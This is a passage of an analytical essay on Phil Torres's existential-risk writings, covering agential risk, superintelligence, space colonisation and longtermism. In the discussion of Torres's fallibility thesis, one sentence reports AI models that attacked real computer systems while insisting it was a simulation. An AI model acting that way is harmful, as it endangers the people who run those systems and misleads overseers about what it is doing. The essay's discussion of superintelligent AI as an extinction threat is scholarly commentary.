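Torres argued that an artificial intelligence becomes an agent in its own right once it reaches human-level intelligence, because it can then make decisions in pursuit of its own goals. Most researchers instead treated artificial intelligence as a dangerous technology. Torres agreed with the many experts who considered superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival.

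Torres's reasons were mostly those of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine with the goal of eliminating human sadness might achieve it by killing all humans, without hating anyone. It would also be very hard to stop, because a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds, and it might think in concepts as far beyond us as the stock market is beyond a chipmunk.

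In the *Bulletin* essay, Torres nevertheless accused the field of a "hardware bias" that had led it to focus exclusively on superintelligent machines and overlook dangerous humans. Superintelligence could be the greatest threat and researchers could still be neglecting the others. "Exclusively" is too strong, however, since the August paper mentions scattered references to terrorists, psychopaths and hate groups in the literature. Torres's better complaint was that these references rarely went into detail.

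Torres's most original claim about AI is the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", the idea that being more intelligent is not strongly connected to making fewer errors. If this is true, even a friendly superintelligence could destroy humanity by mistake. Torres's evidence is that humans, the most intelligent animals on Earth, have caused climate change and mass extinction and invented new ways to destroy themselves.

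The analogy confuses how often an agent makes mistakes with how much damage each mistake does. Chimpanzees have not altered the climate because they lack the power to do so, and they would be no more careful with a nuclear arsenal than we are. Climate change is also a poor example of an error, because people have kept burning fossil fuels long after learning the effects. Much of the problem is that the people who benefit are not the people who suffer, a conflict that a single superintelligence might not face.

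Torres weakened the thesis further in December by citing studies in which more intelligent people have fewer accidents. The two claims can be reconciled if intelligence reduces the number of mistakes but also brings power that makes each one worse. If a superintelligence made a tenth as many mistakes as we do, and each did a thousand times as much damage, the expected damage would be a hundred times greater. This version keeps Torres's warning about friendly machines without requiring that intelligence and error be unrelated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes AI models that discounted evidence that they were attacking real computer systems and acted recklessly while stating that it was all a simulation. This suggests that capable systems can do harm by acting on a false belief, but it does not prove Torres's thesis, especially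 as Anthropic blames biased reasoning and doubts that the models' statements fully reflected what they believed.

### Proposed remedies

In the *Bulletin* essay, Torres suggests making people less dangerous. "Moral bioenhancement", which the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had discussed, would use drugs or genetic engineering to increase empathy and a sense of fairness. Torres adds that cognitive enhancement might reduce accidents.

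However, if everyone had access to destructive weapons, such a programme would have to reach almost everyone. If it failed for one person in a million, 10,000 dangerous people would remain in a population of 10 billion. More empathy might not deter a negative utilitarian, who already wants to end suffering. Cognitive enhancement could also make malicious people more competent, as Persson and Savulescu themselves warned in 2008.

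Torres also suggests in the essay working out which agents would choose which tools. A negative utilitarian would want a weapon that left no survivors to suffer, while someone like Kaczynski would avoid one that might cause extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite RISE in support, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members. It would have had no use for a method that made the planet uninhabitable. Matching agents to tools is probably the most practical result of the framework, because it helps security agencies decide what to watch for.

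Kallenborn and Ackerman want governments to monitor even apocalyptic groups that have never been violent, but they acknowledge that this could threaten freedom of religion and speech. They also worry that a state might use the fear of human extinction as an excuse for brutality. Screening individuals is a worse problem, because a test that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless people would flag 10 million of them in a population of 10 billion.

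By the end of the period, Torres had moved on to larger measures. Their chapter "Superintelligence and the Future of Governance" argues that as small groups gain the power to destroy, states will become unable to keep order, and that a friendly superintelligence might be the only way to restore it. In a podcast interview, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019), they discussed the case for mass surveillance, the problem of false positives, the case for government by a benevolent superintelligence, and whether giving up dangerous technology would be any less fantastical.

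This proposal is hard to reconcile with the August paper, in which Torres argued that even a friendly superintelligence could destroy us with a single mistake. Putting one in charge of the world would give it many opportunities to make such a mistake. The plan makes sense only if the alternative is worse, which again depends on how many people will be able to obtain doomsday weapons.

### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

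Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, the Cambridge centre that Torres visited in 2019, argued in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 article for BBC Future, that most of the danger comes from powerful institutions rather than from people who want to destroy the world. CSER quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". The publisher Penguin, describing his later book *Goliath's Curse*, names the fossil fuel industry, big tech and military-industrial complexes.

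None of these institutions wants humanity to die out, so they would not press Torres's button. They don't fit the category of error very well either. An oil company that knows what its emissions do is risking other people's lives for profit, and Torres's division into terror and error has no clear place for that. In the August paper Torres classes climate change as an accidental by-product of industrial civilisation and does not name an agent responsible for it.

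Kemp's account describes the present better, because these institutions already have the means to cause a catastrophe and the people in Torres's examples did not. Whether this lasts depends on how hard the means are to acquire. In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled biological attacks as a chain of steps, each of which could fail, and found that a few powerful actors could pose a greater risk than many weak ones.

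A simplified example shows why. Suppose an attack has six steps and 1,000 individuals attempt it, each with a 10% chance of completing any given step. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or 0.001. A single state with an 80% chance at each step would have a 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, chance of success. But if new technology raised the individuals' chances to 50% per step, about 16 of them would be expected to succeed. Kemp's emphasis is right in the first case and Torres's in the second.

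Torres later accepted that both approaches were needed. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorts dangerous agents by four possible goals: killing much of the population, destroying civilisation, starting a global war and causing extinction. This improves on the earlier typology, which grouped agents mainly by motive, because people with the same motive can want different outcomes. Torres then asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, and proposes combining agential risk with Kemp's account. In the abstract, Torres dates the agential risk framework to 2018, although the February essay and August paper appeared in 2016.

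The two approaches are easy to confuse. Kemp had used "agents of doom" for institutions that endanger everyone without meaning to. In SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account of the 2023 Stanford conference where Torres presented this work, one of the organisers uses the phrase for people who set out to kill on a vast scale, such as Hitler and the leader of Aum Shinrikyo.

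Kemp's later work suggests one way to connect them. According to Wismayer, Kemp argues in *Humanity's Endgame* that hierarchies tend to promote people high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. If so, personal motives matter most in those who already control a powerful institution. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann had made a similar case in 2020, proposing that societies find ways to keep malevolent people out of power. Such people could do enormous harm without wanting extinction, and unlike Torres's lone attackers, they would not have to build a weapon themselves.

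## From survival as a moral priority to criticism of longtermism

Torres's second book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, came out in October 2017 with a foreword by Martin Rees. Torres had already described many ways humanity might end, and in this book they explained why that would matter so much. Their answer was the "astronomical value thesis": the future could contain immense amounts of happiness, knowledge and moral progress, so an existential catastrophe would destroy far more than the lives of the people it killed. Even a tiny reduction in the risk would therefore be worth a great deal.

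The book is an introduction for students and new scholars. It covers supervolcanoes, asteroids, climate change, nanotechnology and superintelligence, with a lot of space given to agential risk, and then discusses strategies for reducing the danger. Torres also describes biases that lead us to exaggerate the risk, and an "observation selection effect" that leads us to underestimate it. Nobody is left to keep records on a planet where everyone has died, so our long history of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

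The publisher billed the book as "the first scholarly survey of existential risks", but specialists had already written about many of the same hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Torres knew that book and often recommended it. The collection's subject was broader, since a catastrophe can be global without threatening humanity's survival or potential. More narrowly, Torres's book may have been the first single-author introduction to existential risks in particular.

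*Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (Umbrello, 2018), a very favourable review in the journal *Futures*, praised the book's clear prose and its treatment of agential risk. Umbrello's one specific complaint was that transhumanists and posthumanists use the word "posthuman" for different and often contrary ideas, though he conceded that Torres always used it in the transhumanist sense. Umbrello was connected to Torres through IEET, where Umbrello worked and Torres had been an affiliate scholar. The review did not discuss the astronomical value thesis, on which the book's moral argument depends.

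### The dispute with Steven Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker was more hostile to the field in a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that false alarms can be disastrous. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Fear can also make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. Pinker also thought that a probability given for an unprecedented event mostly reflects how confident the forecaster feels.

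Torres (2018), in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, went through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence. Torres admired Pinker's earlier work and agreed that violence had declined, but thought the world could become both more peaceful and more dangerous. They also objected to calling people who worry about existential risk "pessimists", since many of them are transhumanists with very high hopes for technology.

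Torres found faults in Pinker's use of sources. Pinker had quoted the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", because he believed the ecological danger was real. Pinker had also dismissed the Y2K computer bug as barely more serious than a street prophet's sign, but the *New York Times* article he cited said there had been legitimate concerns.

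These corrections undermine Pinker's scholarship more than his argument about probability. In the second part of the critique, Torres cites an informal survey by the Future of Humanity Institute in which the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. But the survey collects the kind of subjective judgements that Pinker distrusts, and some of the experts presumably chose the subject because they already thought the danger was serious. Torres's better argument does not rely on the survey. They argue that if all we know is that very bad things can happen, that is enough to justify spending "modest resources" on investigating them.

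The astronomical value thesis supports spending much more than that. If trillions of lives are at stake, almost any sum is worth paying for a small reduction in risk. Torres seemed to accept this too, since the critique endorses maxipok, Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

Torres repeated the charges against Pinker in Salon in January 2019. Pinker answered three days later on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Coyne remarked that Torres "seems to have it in for the New Atheists". Torres also made a more general case for concern in "Facing Disaster", a paper in the journal *Foresight* that groups the main dangers into three "Great Challenges": environmental damage, the spread of destructive technologies, and superintelligence with the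 wrong values.

### Astronomical waste and the case for delay

The reasoning behind maxipok comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. Even on his lower estimate of how many people our local supercluster could support, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second we delay settling it. This seems to mean that we should develop space technology as fast as possible.

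Bostrom rejects that conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable period is one billion years, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years of delay

For utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing, reducing existential risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four", and speed matters far less than safety.

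Torres challenged maxipok in a June 2018 paper in *Futures*, "Space colonization and suffering risks", despite having endorsed the rule that same year while arguing against Pinker. A suffering risk is a possible event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, gives a popular version of the argument and draws on evolutionary biology and the work of political scientist Daniel Deudney.

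Torres begins with the settlers, who would gradually become different species on different worlds, partly through natural selection but mostly by using technology to alter their bodies and brains. They would also develop their own languages, religions and politics. Some might doubt that the others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them. Each group would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours might mistake this for preparation to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

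On Earth, a government can keep the peace between people who do not trust each other, as Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*. Torres thinks that distance would make this impossible in space, because no police force could work with such long delays. Their example is Gliese 581 d, a planet about 20 light-years away. A message would take about 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. A 2014 paper in *Science* concluded that this planet probably does not exist, but many stars are at least as far away.

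Threats of retaliation would not work either, because there could be billions of species and the victim of an attack might never learn who was responsible. The weapons might include redirected asteroids, or even a particle accelerator that could destroy the universe. A civilisation that feared its neighbours would have good reason to strike first. Torres concluded in *Futures* that "every second of delayed colonization" should be seen as immensely desirable, which reverses Bostrom's complaint about lost seconds.

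Torres proposed replacing maxipok with maximin, the rule that we should choose the option with the best worst case. Settling the galaxy might at worst lead to endless war among trillions of beings, while the worst result of staying on Earth would involve far fewer victims, so maximin favours staying. However, maximin ignores probability, so it would rule out settlement even if the chance of war were one in a billion and every other outcome were wonderful.

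Torres may not have needed a new rule, because maxipok also supports waiting if settling space would make annihilation more likely, as the *Nautilus* essay argues. On Bostrom's figures, a delay of 1,000 years is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than one in a million. Maximin is needed mainly if the catastrophe is very unlikely, and then it is much less clear that we should base the decision on the worst case.

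### Replies from Ćirković and Danaher

Ćirković, Bostrom's co-editor on the 2008 volume, wrote the most detailed reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He called Torres's paper the best of the arguments against settling space but found it unpersuasive. He thanked Torres for comments on the reply.

One of his targets was Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. It would also take at least tens of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare. These objections rule out a galaxy-destroying weapon, but Torres's argument can still hold without one, because a weapon that could wipe out life on one planet would be frightening enough to start an arms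 race.

Ćirković makes a more damaging point about distance. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Between neighbouring stars they would take years or decades, delays he compares to those that ancient empires coped with. Only settlement across a whole galaxy or beyond would involve delays of thousands or millions of years. Torres's case against a common government is therefore weakest for Mars, the only one of these projects that anyone is close to attempting. Torres nevertheless ended the *Nautilus* essay by warning organisations that hope to colonise Mars.

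Ćirković also argues that people on Earth will use the same technologies to become more diverse, and that war between them would be much easier to wage than war across light-years. Torres's reasoning that diversity is dangerous seems to call for suppressing it on Earth too, which Ćirković finds repugnant. Torres could answer that people on Earth can at least share a government. But that government would need a great deal of power to keep the peace between new human species, so Ćirković's worry about repression remains.

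Ćirković is less convincing when he argues that our descendants will leave aggression behind along with the rest of their evolutionary inheritance. The security dilemma requires only fear and uncertainty, not aggression. His warning about aliens depends on whether any other civilisation can colonise the universe, which nobody yet knows. Torres assumes that none can. If one can, and Torres is right about how such civilisations behave, a humanity that stayed on Earth would be an easy target.

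Waiting is also risky, because asteroids and other natural disasters could destroy us while we are confined to one planet. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of about one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that would cause extinction. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would add a risk of about one in 10,000. That risk is small enough to accept if a long delay brings a real gain in safety, but the continuing danger is a strong reason not to stay on Earth forever.

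In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher objected to the form of Torres's argument. As he reconstructs it, the argument shows at most that we could not rule out a catastrophic war in space, not that one is likely. A writer can reach almost any disaster by stringing together enough merely possible events, so Danaher wants researchers to say how plausible a scenario must be before it should affect what we do. He adds that people who reason in this way are the most likely to attack first, because they treat a remote threat as a reason to act. Danaher wrongly presents Bostrom as urging us to colonise space as soon as possible, but this does not affect his criticism of Torres.

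Danaher also suspects that isolation would make war less likely. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over, and he asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. Torres would reply that fear is enough to cause war. But Torres's argument requires colonies to be too far apart to govern one another but close enough to fear one another, and Torres does not estimate how often both would be true.

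Others have reached conclusions similar to Torres's through different arguments. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space*, places the 2018 paper among a growing number of arguments that settling space could be catastrophic. Tomasik (2011) made an earlier one in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which holds that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering but recommends letting its supporters go ahead in exchange for stronger safeguards. This seems more practical than asking every country and company to wait.

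### A longtermist case against maxipok

Some longtermists have since criticised Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the long-term future matters enormously but denies that preventing existential catastrophe is the only good way to improve it. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote a shorter version with Guive Assadi, *Against Maxipok* (2026).

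Their central example is a choice about world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also be somewhat authoritarian and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future when we do, the change in expected value is

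(P<sub>new</sub> − P<sub>old</sub>) × K<sub>old</sub> + P<sub>new</sub> × (K<sub>new</sub> − K<sub>old</sub>)

= (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.04

Maxipok implies choosing the world government even though it makes the future worse overall. The same reasoning counts against Torres's idea of putting a friendly superintelligence in charge, if that also made the future safer but worse overall.

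Maxipok would work if almost every possible future were either close to the best or nearly worthless, an assumption Forethought calls "Dichotomy". This is doubtful partly because different groups might divide space between them and some might use their shares well and others badly, which would leave the total value somewhere in the middle. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore lists a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there as one way to avoid making a bad division permanent. This is close to the delay Torres wanted in 2018, but it does not depend on predicting a war.

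### The break with longtermism

In 2018 Torres questioned whether settling space would lead to a good future. By 2021 they rejected much of what longtermists hoped to find in space. They made this case in the essay "Were the Great Tragedies of History 'Mere Ripples'?" and in articles for Current Affairs and Aeon. The essay's title refers to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. Torres argued that this way of thinking makes present suffering look trivial and could lead people to excuse terrible acts.

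Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as philosophytorres, Torres described their target as "radical utopianism" and the "valuation of imaginary lives". The second phrase clearly departs from their reply to Pinker, in which they had relied on the prospect of "literally trillions and trillions and trillions" of people living worthwhile lives and said that the potential value of the future was one of the two things that drew them to the subject. In Aeon they acknowledged the change and called themselves a former longtermist who had published a book defending the idea and had come to think it dangerous.

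To show the danger, Torres borrowed a thought experiment from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the US president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who or where the person is. Should the president kill everyone in Germany? Gottlieb reports an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> expected future people, which assumes a 1% chance that humanity lasts for the billion years or so that Earth remains habitable. Removing the threat would then save

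10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 1,000,000,000 expected lives

Germany has about 83 million people, so the attack comes out ahead even without any settlements in space.

Longtermists have a good answer to this. Someone can believe that future people matter enormously and also that mass murder is wrong, just as a doctor can want to save as many lives as possible and still refuse to kill one patient to provide organs for five others. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that we must never give in to the temptation to do whatever it takes, and Gottlieb also leaves room for moral limits on how we may pursue better outcomes. Longtermism therefore doesn't require atrocities. But Torres also worries about what believers might do in practice, and a moral limit offers less protection if they think the stakes are almost infinite.

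Another reply is that longtermism does not depend on maximizing the number of happy lives. Gottlieb points out that the far future also matters greatly to someone who cares about average wellbeing, because most of the people in the average have yet to be born. The argument is weaker on a strict "person-affecting" view, under which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The philosopher John Broome observed that if a person had never lived, there would be nobody for whom this was worse. Torres's phrase "imaginary lives" expresses a similar thought. Gottlieb finds the strict view implausible, but it is a serious position in population ethics, not simply a misunderstanding of longtermism.

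When an effective altruist responded to the criticisms on the forum, Torres said that virtually every point misrepresented what they had written. Torres also fell out with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, for which they had written before 2017. In November 2022, Politico reported Torres's account that the institute pushed them out and removed their writing from its website after they turned against it and opposed its optimism about technology, including by calling for a moratorium on AI development. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

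Torres also gave up transhumanism, which they had supported for about a decade. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped it with longtermism, effective altruism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements have roots in eugenics and are driving the race to build artificial general intelligence.

Torres continued to worry about extinction, and in August 2022 they wrote an essay for the *Washington Post* on how AI could accidentally wipe out humanity. But their reasons had changed. They told the *Observer* in 2023 that human extinction would not be bad in itself if it came about without violence, for example through falling birth rates, though they did not wish to promote it. On this view, a sudden extinction is terrible because of the harm to the people who die. Bostrom had considered a similar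 position in 2003. He calculated that in an extinction the six billion people then alive would lose an average of 40 years each, and concluded that on this basis alone preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

In essays for Truthdig in 2025, Torres warned about technologists who want digital beings to replace humanity, an attitude Torres calls "pro-extinctionism". Ten years earlier, Torres had invented *Gedanken experimentus* to show that we might welcome being replaced by a better species. The two positions are partly compatible, because nobody in that story had to die to make room for the new species.
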